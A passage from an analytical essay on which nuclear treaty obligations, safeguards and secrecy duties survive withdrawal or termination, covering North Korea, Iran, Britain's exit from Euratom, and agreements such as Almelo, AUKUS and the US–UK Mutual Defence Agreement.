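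Joyner argues that the Council exceeds its powers if it orders a state to rejoin a treaty, because treaties bind only states that consent to them. This objection is stronger against the demand that North Korea return to the NPT than against the decision on weapons and inspections. North Korea consented to the UN Charter, which gives the Council wide powers to deal with threats to peace, and the Council can impose obligations on a state without making it a party to another treaty. But this method works only if none of the five permanent members vetoes the resolution. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that Russia objected at the 2026 conference to language calling on North Korea to give up its weapons.

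None of these legal positions has restored inspections at Yongbyon for long. A small IAEA team returned in 2007 during negotiations, and North Korea expelled it in April 2009. The agency now monitors the site mainly through satellite images.

In 1977 North Korea accepted item-specific safeguards on a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union. If the 1992 agreement did end, the agency could argue that this earlier agreement had revived. It could then claim a right to inspect that reactor, but not the larger reactor or the plutonium from the 8,000 rods.

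### Iran at the end of 2026

Iran remains a party to the NPT, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement is still in force. In November its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, confirmed that Iran remains committed to the treaty but said that it cannot cooperate with the IAEA as it would in normal circumstances, according to an Al Jazeera report in the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026).

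Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, which the 2025 strikes did not damage. Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that the stock included about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further.

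Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. According to a confidential IAEA report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

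Iran argues that war has made normal inspections impossible. In September it told the IAEA that they were "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, told Al Jazeera that the agency has no established procedure for inspecting bombed facilities, and that Iranians fear its findings would help the United States and Israel choose their next targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that there is no technical obstacle and that inspectors have long been ready. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, calls access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

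The law of treaties excuses a state from a duty it can no longer perform only within narrow limits, and a temporary obstacle suspends the duty without ending it. Danger and rubble could justify delaying an inspection of a collapsed tunnel, but they are a poor excuse for failing to report in writing what has happened to the uranium. Iran's fear of another attack is a more serious reason, since a report that located the uranium would help anyone planning to bomb it. The safeguards agreement deals with that risk by requiring the agency to protect confidential information, but it does not let Iran withhold the information out of distrust of the agency.

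Iranian politicians are seriously discussing withdrawal. PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a withdrawal bill in September. In November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, suggested that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed, according to *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The treaty requires a departing state's notice to identify extraordinary events that have jeopardised its supreme interests, which Iran could easily do.

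If Iran gave notice tomorrow, its duties would continue in full for three months. After that, each would need its own legal basis:

| What Iran has or owes | Possible basis for a continuing duty | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| The overdue account of its enriched uranium | Article 70, as a duty that fell due before the exit | Fairly good |
| Inspection of that uranium | Article 70, on the view of Perez and Carlson | Weak |
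| Fuel at Bushehr | Russia's supply agreements | Depends on their terms |
| The Tehran Research Reactor | The 1967 project agreement with the IAEA | Good, if its terms still apply |
| Violations before the exit | The law of state responsibility | Good, but the remedy is unclear |
| Uranium enriched after the exit | Security Council resolutions | Disputed |

From 2006 to 2010, the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the IAEA. It lifted those orders under the 2015 nuclear deal. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore them, but Iran, Russia and China deny that the procedure was valid. If the European governments are right, the orders bind Iran whether or not it stays in the NPT, as Resolution 1874 binds North Korea.

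Joyner wrote in 2012 that if Iran withdrew, all the international rules binding it on nuclear weapons "would disappear". That was an overstatement, because the Security Council's original orders were in force at the time and Iran was a party to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. His claim is closer to the truth for the uranium that matters most. Iran enriched it at home, in centrifuges derived from designs it bought on the black market, so no lawful supplier can invoke a peaceful-use pledge or a right to have the uranium returned.

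Iran is still a party to the NPT, but the four Western governments said in their joint statement in November that the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" of that uranium. This means that inspectors can no longer connect their last verified figures with whatever exists now. If Iran left the treaty and a tribunal then ruled that safeguards continued on all the material it had on the day it left, inspectors would have to start from a June 2025 count and rely on Iran's statements for anything after that.

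## What Britain still owed after leaving Euratom

Britain negotiated its exit from Euratom, whereas North Korea announced its exit from the NPT with a day's notice and agreed no terms with anyone. Britain's terms cover almost everything Euratom had done for it. Euratom is also a closer model for a joint laboratory than the NPT, because it ran inspections itself and owned its members' fissile material.

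Before Britain left Euratom, European Commission inspectors checked the nuclear material in its civil plants. Euratom formally owned the plutonium and enriched uranium there, but the companies and governments that held these materials had an unlimited right to use and consume them. Euratom's agreements with outside suppliers, including the United States and Canada, also covered material in Britain. After leaving, Britain could no longer rely on those agreements (Nuclear Engineering International, 2019).

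Britain needed replacement agreements more than most other members would have. It is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the main legal barrier to military use of its imported uranium is the suppliers' conditions rather than the NPT.

Britain left Euratom on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules applied there until the transition period ended on 31 December. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation then took over safeguards, as planned in its *UK SSAC and safeguards post-Brexit*. American nuclear supplies to Britain also stayed under the US–Euratom agreement until 31 December, according to Morgan Lewis' *Update on Status of US-UK 123 Agreement Regarding Nuclear Trade* (2020).

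### The exit terms

Without an agreement, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, or the customary rule behind it, would have left Britain and Euratom in a dispute over who owned the fissile material in Britain. Euratom could have claimed that its title survived, like the uranium buyer's in the earlier example. Britain would have replied that Euratom's ownership was part of membership and ended with it. The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020), usually called the Withdrawal Agreement, settles this and other nuclear questions in Articles 79 to 85. None of these articles has an end date of its own.

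Article 80 makes Britain solely responsible for handling the nuclear material on its territory in line with the relevant treaties, and for meeting its own duties to the IAEA and under the NPT. This mainly protects Euratom, which could hardly take responsibility for material it no longer inspected.

Article 84 transferred Euratom's inspection equipment in Britain to British ownership. Britain had to pay the equipment's value in the EU's 2020 accounts and took over any liabilities attached to it. This was a single transaction, so little of the duty remains once Britain has paid.

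Article 85 will last much longer. Under it, Britain keeps ultimate responsibility for the spent fuel and radioactive waste it generated that are now in EU countries. Without this rule, a country that had taken British fuel for processing could have become responsible for the waste after Britain left.

### The rights Euratom kept over other people's plutonium

Article 83 ended Euratom's ownership of fissile material in Britain and gave full ownership of each batch to whoever had the right to use it. British users had no further duties to Euratom as the former owner, but Euratom kept several rights over material in Britain that belonged to users in the EU.

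Suppose a Belgian power company had a tonne of plutonium at Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England, when the transition ended. The company now owns it. Under Article 83(3):

1. Euratom can require the company to deposit the plutonium with Euratom's Supply Agency, or in another store that the European Commission supervises or could supervise.
2. Euratom can make contracts to supply the plutonium to a buyer in Britain or any other country outside the EU.
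3. The company must follow the rule on advance notice of exports in Euratom's 2005 safeguards regulation.
4. The Belgian authorities must authorise any export to a country outside the EU.
5. Euratom can use any other right that its treaty gave it as the owner.

The fifth item makes the change of ownership largely formal for this material, because Euratom gave up title to it but kept the powers that came with ownership. The stated purpose is to protect the EU's common supply policy and its nuclear market, including the level of safeguards.

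The deposit right could be the most disruptive. The Commission no longer inspects British stores, so Euratom might have to move the plutonium to the continent or get Britain to accept Commission supervision at Sellafield. Article 83 does not specify who would pay, although it links the right to the two sides' general duty of good faith.

Euratom still had a role in a recent transfer of Italian nuclear material. In February 2025 the British energy minister told Parliament that Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority would take ownership of about 1.58 tonnes of Italian plutonium and 700 tonnes of Italian reprocessed uranium, all of it already in Britain (Shanks, 2025, *Management of Italian Nuclear Materials in the UK*). The Euratom Supply Agency had agreed to the transactions, which fits its contracting power under the second item, though the minister did not mention Article 83. He said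 the revenue would cover the cost of managing the material, so the Italian side was evidently paying Britain to take it, and a right to demand plutonium back is worth less when the owner would pay to get rid of it.

Article 83 does not specify whether Euratom's rights follow the material after a sale to a British owner. They apply where the right of use "is with" an EU user, which suggests they end with the sale. If so, the Supply Agency's approval was Euratom's last chance to influence what happened to the Italian plutonium.

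These rights now cover very little separated plutonium. ONR's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom* give a total of 140.9 tonnes at the end of 2024, of which 24.1 tonnes belonged to foreign owners. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), Japan owned 21.713 tonnes of that and Italy 1.58 tonnes, which leaves about 0.8 tonnes for other foreign owners. Article 83(3) does not apply to Japan's share.

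The Italian sale should have reduced the foreign-owned plutonium in Britain to about 22.5 tonnes and raised the British-owned total from 116.8 to about 118.4 tonnes. Japan still owned about 21.7 tonnes of the plutonium in Britain at the end of 2025, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Britain holds about a quarter of the world's separated plutonium, based on the global estimate of 570 tonnes in IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

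### One inspection agreement ends and another begins

From 1978, Britain, Euratom and the IAEA had a three-party safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/263. Britain signed its own agreement with the IAEA, INFCIRC/951, in June 2018. The text, in the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), let Britain choose when it would start by giving the agency at least a month's notice. INFCIRC/951 came into force at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020. INFCIRC/263 ended at the same moment, under its Article 25(b), according to a separate IAEA notice. Britain therefore avoided the gap that India and the agency had to cover at Tarapur.

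Under INFCIRC/951, a voluntary offer agreement, the IAEA chooses which of Britain's listed civil facilities to inspect. Britain may remove facilities or material for national security reasons if it gives the agency advance notice. The agreement lasts as long as Britain belongs to the NPT, but either side may end it on six months' notice if, after consultation, it considers the agreement can no longer serve its purpose.

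Article 81 of the Withdrawal Agreement also obliges Britain to run its own safeguards system, with "equivalent effectiveness and coverage" to the one Euratom provided in Britain in line with INFCIRC/263 "as amended". The drafting is odd because INFCIRC/263 ended with the transition period, just as Article 81 began to apply.

Britain could argue that the reference now means INFCIRC/951, since that agreement serves the same purpose as the earlier one. But a new agreement between different parties is not an amendment, and the IAEA recorded the earlier agreement as terminated. This reading would also weaken Article 81, because Britain and the IAEA could lower the standard by changing their agreement without asking Euratom.

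The duty still has content even though its benchmark has ended. A treaty can take a standard from a document that is no longer in force, just as a contract can set a price by last year's price list. Article 81 is most sensibly read as fixing the standard as it stood at the end of 2020. The Withdrawal Agreement's general rule supports this reading, because it normally takes references to EU law to mean the law on the last day of the transition period.

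On that reading, Britain need not copy the stricter parts of Euratom's 2025 safeguards regulation, but its own safeguards may not fall below the 2020 level. The two systems could therefore diverge without either side breaking the agreement. Negotiators who want a departing member to keep up with later improvements would have to write that requirement into the exit terms.

Article 81 also does not specify who should carry out the inspections. Euratom's inspectors worked for the European Commission, while ONR is a British body inspecting British plants. ONR could inspect as often and as carefully as Euratom did, but other governments have less reason to rely on a state's inspection of itself.

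The difference already affects outside estimates. IPFM counts France's 99.25 tonnes of civil plutonium as internationally safeguarded because Euratom inspects it. Its worldwide total of 165 tonnes of safeguarded or monitored plutonium is too small to include the plutonium that Britain owns. IPFM also lists Britain's 501 kg of unirradiated civil highly enriched uranium as outside international safeguards. The plutonium total may be somewhat too low, since ONR refers to some separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards without giving the amount or the owner.

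### Old deliveries from outside suppliers

Article 82 requires Britain to fulfil any specific obligations in Euratom's agreements with outside suppliers if they concern nuclear items that were in Britain when the transition ended, or to agree other arrangements with the supplier. Only Euratom and the EU can straightforwardly enforce this, because the suppliers are not parties to the Withdrawal Agreement. A supplier could claim a right under Article 82 only by showing that the parties intended to give it one.

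A direct agreement is safer, and the main suppliers obtained one. The American agreement (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2018) entered into force on 31 December 2020, according to the US State Department's *Nuclear energy* (2020). The agreement treats older items as if they had been supplied under it, provided they are on inventories that the two governments draw up together. If officials left something off, the United States would have to persuade Britain to add it or rely on Article 82.

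The Canadian agreement took effect the same day. The text printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2023) automatically covers older items that were subject to Canada's agreement with Euratom, originated in one country and were in the other when the new agreement began. The governments must list these items too, but the items are covered even if they are not listed.

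The Canadian wording is unclear about plutonium. If a British reactor made plutonium from Canadian uranium in 2005, the plutonium arguably originated in Britain, where it still is, and so fails the test. Canada could reply that the agreement also covers anything produced or derived from covered items, which would include the uranium left in the same fuel. Canada has the better argument, but a careful joint list would avoid the dispute.

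The new British–Australian agreement, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, automatically covers items that were subject to the two countries' 1979 agreement, which ended when the new one began. Items already under Australia's agreement with Euratom were covered only if the two governments agreed to include them.

The Australian survival clause is less carefully drafted. If the new agreement ends, the duties continue for material and equipment "transferred while this Agreement was in force". Read literally, this leaves out uranium that arrived in 1995, even though the agreement covers it today, and plutonium that formed in a British reactor, because it was never transferred.

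Australia could cite another article, under which covered items remain subject to the agreement until they leave the country, become unusable or irrecoverable, or both governments agree to release them. Britain would reply that nothing can remain subject to an agreement that no longer exists, and that the survival clause preserves this article only for transferred items. The Canadian agreement, signed ten weeks later, avoids the problem by covering items that were "subject to this Agreement while it was in force". Australia has time to ask for the same wording, because neither side can use the ordinary termination clause until 2051.

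Britain and Japan already had an agreement from 1998, so they did not need a new one. But it relied on Euratom safeguards and the three-party agreement with the IAEA, both of which were about to stop applying in Britain. The two governments agreed to use British safeguards and INFCIRC/951 instead until they could amend the text, in an exchange of notes published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The amendments took effect on 1 September 2021, eight months after the transition ended, and are set out in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2023).

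Because the 1998 agreement stayed in force, its conditions continued to apply to material it already covered. The protocol also strengthened Japan's position by extending the right of return, which had covered only nuclear material, to equipment and other material. Japan can also use this right if Britain ends or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

#### Turning plutonium into waste

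The American conditions may soon affect how Britain disposes of its plutonium. In January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise the plutonium it owns at Sellafield, according to IPFM's *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025). Immobilisation means fixing the plutonium in a solid, such as a ceramic, so that it is hard to recover and suitable for disposal. Britain will need American consent to immobilise any plutonium that carries American conditions, because the agreement restricts changes to its form.

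The United States has given that consent in advance for plants on an agreed list. The 2018 list names Sellafield for reprocessing but no British plant for other changes to plutonium. Britain can add one by sending a notice with details of the plant, and the United States may only confirm receipt in its reply. The United States can still suspend its consent if objective evidence points to a serious security threat or a significantly greater risk of proliferation. That would be hard to show for a plant built to make plutonium unusable.

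The finished blocks would remain subject to American conditions until both governments agreed that the plutonium was no longer usable, as under the US–India agreement. Under the Canadian agreement, the two governments must accept the IAEA's finding on this point.

### The new agreement between Britain and Euratom

Britain and Euratom also needed terms for future trade with each other. Their nuclear cooperation agreement (Council of the European Union, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2021) lasts thirty years, then renews every ten years unless one side gives notice. It forbids any military use of the items it covers.

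New deliveries come under the agreement through written notice and confirmation, much as in the American agreements with Russia and India. Material that was already in Britain or the EU is covered only if the authorities add it, either through procedures in their administrative arrangements or by a joint decision.

The cooperation agreement's ban on military use does not cover German-owned enriched uranium that was in a British plant at the end of 2020, unless someone has added it. Euratom's rights under Article 83 still apply to that uranium, because the agreement leaves earlier agreements between the two sides unaffected. Article 79 defines safeguards as checks that users do not divert material from its declared use. Uranium declared as civil therefore has some protection, but no express peaceful-use pledge like the one for new deliveries.

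The cooperation agreement handles its dependence on other treaties better than the old inspection arrangements did. If any of the IAEA agreements it relies on ends, the side concerned must promptly conclude an equivalent one. If that side can't, it must apply equivalent safeguards itself, and if that is also impossible, Britain and Euratom must arrange them together.

Under its survival clause, sixteen of the twenty-five articles continue after suspension, termination or expiry, including those on peaceful use, safeguards, transfers abroad, reprocessing and confidentiality. They last as long as covered items remain with the other side, or until both sides agree that nuclear material is unusable or cannot practicably be recovered.

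The list of surviving articles leaves out Article 19, which sets up a joint committee. But the surviving articles on disputes and serious breaches require the two sides to hold talks in that committee before going to arbitration or stopping cooperation. A state that wanted to delay could argue that the committee no longer existed. An arbitrator would probably answer that the parties must have meant it to continue for these purposes, but adding Article 19 to the list would have prevented the argument.

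The right of return is on the list, unlike the one in the US–India agreement. The supplier may demand its items back if the cooperation agreement is suspended or terminated, and the text has no provision for compensation. It is less clear whether the right applies when the agreement expires, because the survival clause lists termination and expiry separately, while the return clause covers only suspension and termination. However, the agreement expires only if one side gives notice of its intention to "terminate" it, so expiry may count as termination.

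The agreements differ on the older material they cover and on whether two useful powers survive their end:

| Partner | Older material covered | Regular reporting survives | Right of return survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Items on joint inventories | No | No |
| Canada | Items that meet the tests on origin and location | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Items under the 1979 agreement, and others by joint decision | Yes, for items transferred under the new agreement | Yes, for the same items |
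| Euratom | Items the authorities add later | Only if the administrative arrangements require it | Yes |

The American negotiators preserved the ban on military use, the safeguards and the vetoes, but not the article that lets each side ask for an inventory. They also kept the power to demand records and send inspectors if IAEA safeguards stop. But while IAEA inspections continue, the United States could lack a regular account of the material, even though its conditions on that material would still be valid.

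### Which duties continued

| Duty or right before exit | Result | Present basis |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's own duties to the IAEA and under the NPT | Continued | Those treaties, and Article 80 |
| Euratom inspections in Britain | Replaced by British inspections | Article 81 and British law |
| Three-party safeguards agreement | Replaced | INFCIRC/951 |
| Conditions owed to the United States, Canada and Australia through Euratom | Replaced | Direct agreements, with Article 82 in reserve |
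| Conditions owed to Japan | Continued, with amendments | The 1998 agreement |
| Euratom's ownership of fissile material in Britain | Ended | Article 83(1) |
| Euratom's powers over material held for British users | Ended | None |
| Euratom's powers over material held for EU users | Continued | Article 83(3) |
| EU users' right to use their material in Britain | Continued, now with ownership | Article 83(2) and (4) |
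| Euratom's ownership of inspection equipment in Britain | Ended, in return for payment | Article 84 |
| Responsibility for British waste in the EU | Continued | Article 85 |

The Withdrawal Agreement has separate rules for data and classified information. Very little in the table depends on the default rule in Article 70. Even where a duty continued, the parties usually gave it a new written basis before the old one ended. They could do so because each side still wanted something from the other. Britain needed fuel and spare parts for its reactors, and EU companies had material in British stores.

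### The British system in operation

British operators now keep their accounts under the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes 20 on-site inspections that year. ONR took no formal action after 18 of them and asked for improvements after the other two. It also made eleven assessments of operators' documents and found gaps in two, both concerning plans for accounting and control. ONR says the operators are correcting them.

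ONR sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports in 2025, containing about 500,000 lines of data. It also processed the reports that Britain owes under its agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Euratom. The IAEA made 31 inspections at four facilities on two sites and, by ONR's account, was satisfied with how Britain was meeting its obligations.

The accounting records at British sites do not always match the reports the IAEA receives, because British law and INFCIRC/951 require different formats and some details change when records are converted. ONR was still helping the agency understand the differences in 2025, five years after the new system began. These differences make a real discrepancy harder to notice, though they do not suggest that any material is missing.

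So far, Britain has made modest use of its power to remove material from safeguards. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025* lists material used as radiation shielding and small quantities for research, analysis and instruments. One notice covered five grams of uranium.

These figures suggest that the system works, but they come from the body that runs it and do not show that it is as effective as Euratom's was. Showing that would require a comparison with Euratom's inspections in Britain before 2021, including how many inspectors came, how long they stayed and how much material they measured. Article 81 requires equivalence but does not call for such a comparison.

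The 2019 regulations are also changing. The government published a review of them in 2023 and consulted on amendments in 2025. ONR hoped the new version would take effect during 2026. If the amendments narrowed the regulations' coverage, Euratom could object under Article 81, and the two sides would have to decide what the 2020 standard had been.

A more immediate change will come at Sellafield, where a new plant is due to start operating in 2028. Workers will repackage or treat cans of plutonium there and move them to a different store. INFCIRC/951 ties inspections to facilities the IAEA has chosen, so plutonium moved to another building on the same site could drop out of inspection. Britain and the IAEA have therefore agreed that the agency will add the new store to its list, aiming to keep the present quantity of plutonium under safeguards.

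## Secrecy duties that outlast an agreement

When Britain took over Italy's plutonium at Sellafield, Italy no longer had it. A government can't give up information that way. If it returns a reactor drawing, it still employs the engineers who studied it and may have kept a copy, and no inspector can measure how much it still knows. Secrecy can also end in a day if someone publishes the information.

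Nuclear survival clauses usually keep obligations in force for as long as the recipient has the supplied items. This test works badly for knowledge, and negotiators of secrecy agreements have mostly chosen other ways to set when the duties end.

### What four agreements keep secret

Governments that often exchange secrets sign a general agreement on how to protect them. Britain and Portugal signed one in September 2025, though it had not entered into force by December. Either government may end it on six months' notice. After the agreement ends, each government must keep protecting any classified information it received "for as long as it remains classified", unless the originating government agrees otherwise.

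The receiving government may not lower the classification without the originator's written consent. The originator therefore controls how long the duty lasts, and can prolong it for decades by never reviewing the file. The recipient must destroy information it no longer needs, but the originator can require it to return paper documents and other non-electronic material instead. Ending the agreement does not in itself require the recipient to return or destroy anything.

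Clauses like this matter most when governments fall out. Japan and South Korea have an agreement on military secrets that renews every year unless one side gives ninety days' notice to end it. If it ends, everything already provided stays protected, with no end date, under the text in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic*. In August 2019 South Korea announced that it would end the agreement because of Japanese export restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea to scrap military info-sharing pact with Japan* (2019). It suspended that decision in November, just before the agreement would have lapsed, and withdrew its notices in March 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'... All Public Notices from Moon Era Withdrawn*. Had the trade dispute ended the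 agreement, the survival clause would still have barred each side from revealing the secrets it had already received from the other.

#### Almelo

The Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in 1970, is closer to a joint laboratory. The three governments pooled their research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and set up joint companies to use it. The treaty's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*) shows that it entered into force on 19 July 1971 and lists no end date.

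After the first ten years, any of the three could leave on a year's notice. The governments would then have to negotiate the consequences, including how to keep protecting classified information. Until they agreed, the existing rules on secrecy and safeguards, and against helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, would stay in force. A departing state therefore could not escape these duties by refusing to negotiate. The 1963 treaty covering India's Tarapur plant had no such rule to keep inspections going after the treaty expired.

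The default leaves out Article IV, which lets each government use information from the others only for the collaboration. It also leaves out Article III, which stops the three from exploiting centrifuges commercially on their own. If the Netherlands left, it would have to keep German centrifuge designs secret, but it could argue that it was free to build a competing plant with them. Germany might reply that Article 70 preserves the restriction on information already delivered. That argument would be difficult to make, since the negotiators listed three articles that continue and Article IV was not one of them. Patents and company contracts might still prevent the Netherlands from building the plant.

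It is also unclear who could release jointly produced secrets after a state leaves. A committee of the three governments decides unanimously on any transfer outside their territories, but the article creating the committee is not among those that continue. The departing state could argue that the continuing secrecy procedures preserve its veto, while its former partners could argue that it has lost its seat.

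The best-known leak happened while the treaty was in force. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor from 1972 and took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975. The treaty leaves prosecution to the country where a leak occurs. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

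#### AUKUS

AUKUS is a security partnership through which Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024) sets the terms for sharing reactor technology. It took effect on 17 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), and runs until the end of 2075. Any of the three governments can terminate it for all of them on a year's notice.

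Most of the conditions on shared information continue indefinitely after the agreement expires or is terminated. They also cover information that "results from or is derived from" what a partner supplied. An Australian design based on an American one would therefore carry the same restrictions, and Australia could not pass either design to another country unless all three governments agreed in writing.

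The surviving rules on inventions reach even further. Suppose that in 2080 an engineer working for the Australian government uses American information to invent a better reactor pump. Under the wording of Article XI, Australia would have to transfer the rights to the United States and would keep only a permanent free licence for government and defence use.

If one government terminates the agreement or materially breaches it, the others may each demand the return or destruction of the information they supplied. Terminating the agreement does not give a government this right. If the United States terminated it in 2040, it could not use this clause to recover its reactor secrets from Australia unless another party had materially breached the agreement, though Australia would still have to protect them. Expiry in 2075 would not give any of the three governments this right either.

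The right is not on the list of provisions that survive termination. A recipient might therefore argue that the supplier must make its demand before termination takes effect, as with the right of return in the US–India agreement. The AUKUS wording gives the supplier a stronger reply than the US–India agreement does, because termination is one of the events that create the right. But even a demand made in time would remove only documents and computer files, and a naval engineer who had maintained a reactor for ten years would still know how it worked.

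#### The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement

Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear weapons information under their Mutual Defence Agreement since 1958. For 66 years, no clause covered what would happen to that information if the agreement ended. The two governments added one in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024). The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024, according to a library catalogue entry from East Carolina University.

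A model for the omitted clause already existed in a NATO agreement on atomic information, printed by Overheid.nl (1965), which required members to keep protecting the information they had received after the agreement ended. The risk under the Mutual Defence Agreement was small, because the whole agreement can end only if both governments consent, and they could settle the terms then.

The text as amended, compiled by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, keeps security standards and limits on use and sharing in force indefinitely. One of the surviving articles sets a minimum level of protection, based on the security arrangements in effect when the agreement began. The agreement does not require either side to return or destroy information when it ends. Unlike AUKUS, it assigns rights only in inventions made while it is in force.

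| | Britain–Portugal | Almelo | AUKUS | US–UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What survives | Protection of classified information | Secrecy, safeguards and the ban on helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire weapons | Most conditions on information, including derived information | Security, limits on use and sharing, and rights in inventions |
| For how long | While the information is classified | Until the governments agree new terms | No end date | No end date |
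| Return or destruction | Destruction when no longer needed, or return of non-electronic material if the originator requires it | Not required | Destruction of classified documents when no longer needed, and return or destruction on demand after a breach or termination by another party | Not required by the agreement |
| Who may consent to release | The originator | All three governments while the treaty is in force, unclear after an exit | All three governments for release to other countries | The originator |

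### The information Britain already had

When Britain left the EU and Euratom, each side held a large amount of the other's information. Part Three, Title VII of the Withdrawal Agreement imposes duties covering information that one side obtained before the transition ended on 31 December 2020, or later under the Agreement itself.

Article 74 applies EU rules on classified information, including Euratom's, to secrets that Britain received and to secrets that the EU or its members received from Britain. Neither duty has an end date, so a document stays protected until its originator declassifies it or its holder destroys it.

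Article 72 requires British public bodies to continue respecting EU limits on the use and storage of other information they hold, and to erase it when EU rules require. The EU may not treat information from Britain differently merely because Britain has left.

Article 71 applies EU data-protection law to personal data about people outside Britain that organisations in Britain handled under EU law before the transition ended. Unusually, this duty is suspended while the European Commission recognises British law as giving adequate protection, which it first did in June 2021. If that recognition lapsed, Britain would have to protect the old data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. British organisations would then need to identify which records the duty covered, much as IAEA inspectors would need to identify old material if an earlier safeguards agreement revived.

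Classified information sent since then comes under a separate treaty, the Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021). Britain protects this information under its own laws, at a level equivalent to that for British secrets. Two similar documents can therefore come under different rules because one arrived in December 2020 and the other a few months later. The newer treaty ends automatically if the main EU–UK trade agreement ends, but information already exchanged stays protected.

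A stock rule is easier to apply than a general promise of continued secrecy, if someone recorded when each document arrived. It is less helpful with what people have learned, because a British official who spent years in Euratom meetings could not say which parts of her expertise came from a particular classified paper.

### What inspectors and staff take with them

Inspectors also learn secrets, so paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to other states, with two main exceptions. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards work, and it may publish summarized information about nuclear material if the Board and the states concerned agree.

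The first exception is a weak point because the Board consists of 35 governments. Paragraph 5 binds the agency but not the diplomats who read its reports, and journalists regularly obtain those reports within hours.

The model safeguards agreement has no clause preserving the IAEA's secrecy duty after the agreement ends. If Iran left the NPT, the IAEA's promise of secrecy under its safeguards agreement with Iran could end along with Iran's duty to accept inspections. Iran would still have some protection, because the IAEA's Statute separately forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work. Like the duties covered by Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, this one also has a source outside the agreement.

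The IAEA's staff rules continue the duty of discretion after a person leaves, again with no end date. The duty is harder to enforce then, because the agency can no longer dismiss an inspector who discloses confidential information. It would need a national court to act, and the former inspector might claim immunity for official work unless the agency waived it. Britain, Australia and the United States chose not to rely on these rules for submarine reactors. The AUKUS agreement obliges them to keep classified reactor information from the IAEA altogether, and that obligation also outlasts the agreement.

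The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed secrecy rules. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, where they may see a company's processes. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, staff sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after their duties end, with no time limit.

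The treaty's continuing ban and the personal agreement's five-year term seem to conflict, but both can apply if the agreement is treated as an additional, temporary means of enforcement. A former inspector would no doubt prefer to read the specific five-year term as the real limit. The annex allows the organisation's director-general to waive immunity for serious breaches, but exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. A company that lost a valuable process through a leak would have to seek compensation from the individual, who probably could not pay.

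### Permanent secrecy or a fixed term

Khan's theft is a good argument against short secrecy terms. Pakistan built its first centrifuges from the designs he took, and Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, descends from them. If the three Almelo governments had agreed to protect each design for twenty years, the protection would have run out in the 1990s, when the designs could still help a state enrich uranium. Reactor fuel designs and chemical recipes may lose their commercial value much sooner.

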